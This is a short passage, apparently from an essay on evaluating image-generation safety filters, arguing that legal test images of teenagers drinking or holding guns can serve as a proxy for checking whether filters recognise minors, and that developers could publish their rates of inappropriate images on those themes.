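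Tests using pictures of underage drinking could be a partial substitute too, since they also require a filter to recognise that someone looks under 18. A filter that often mistakes sixteen-year-olds for adults in pictures with beer may make the same mistake in other pictures. Pictures of a teenager with a beer or a gun are legal to generate in most countries, so the law on abuse images is no reason for developers to withhold their rates of inappropriate images on those themes.
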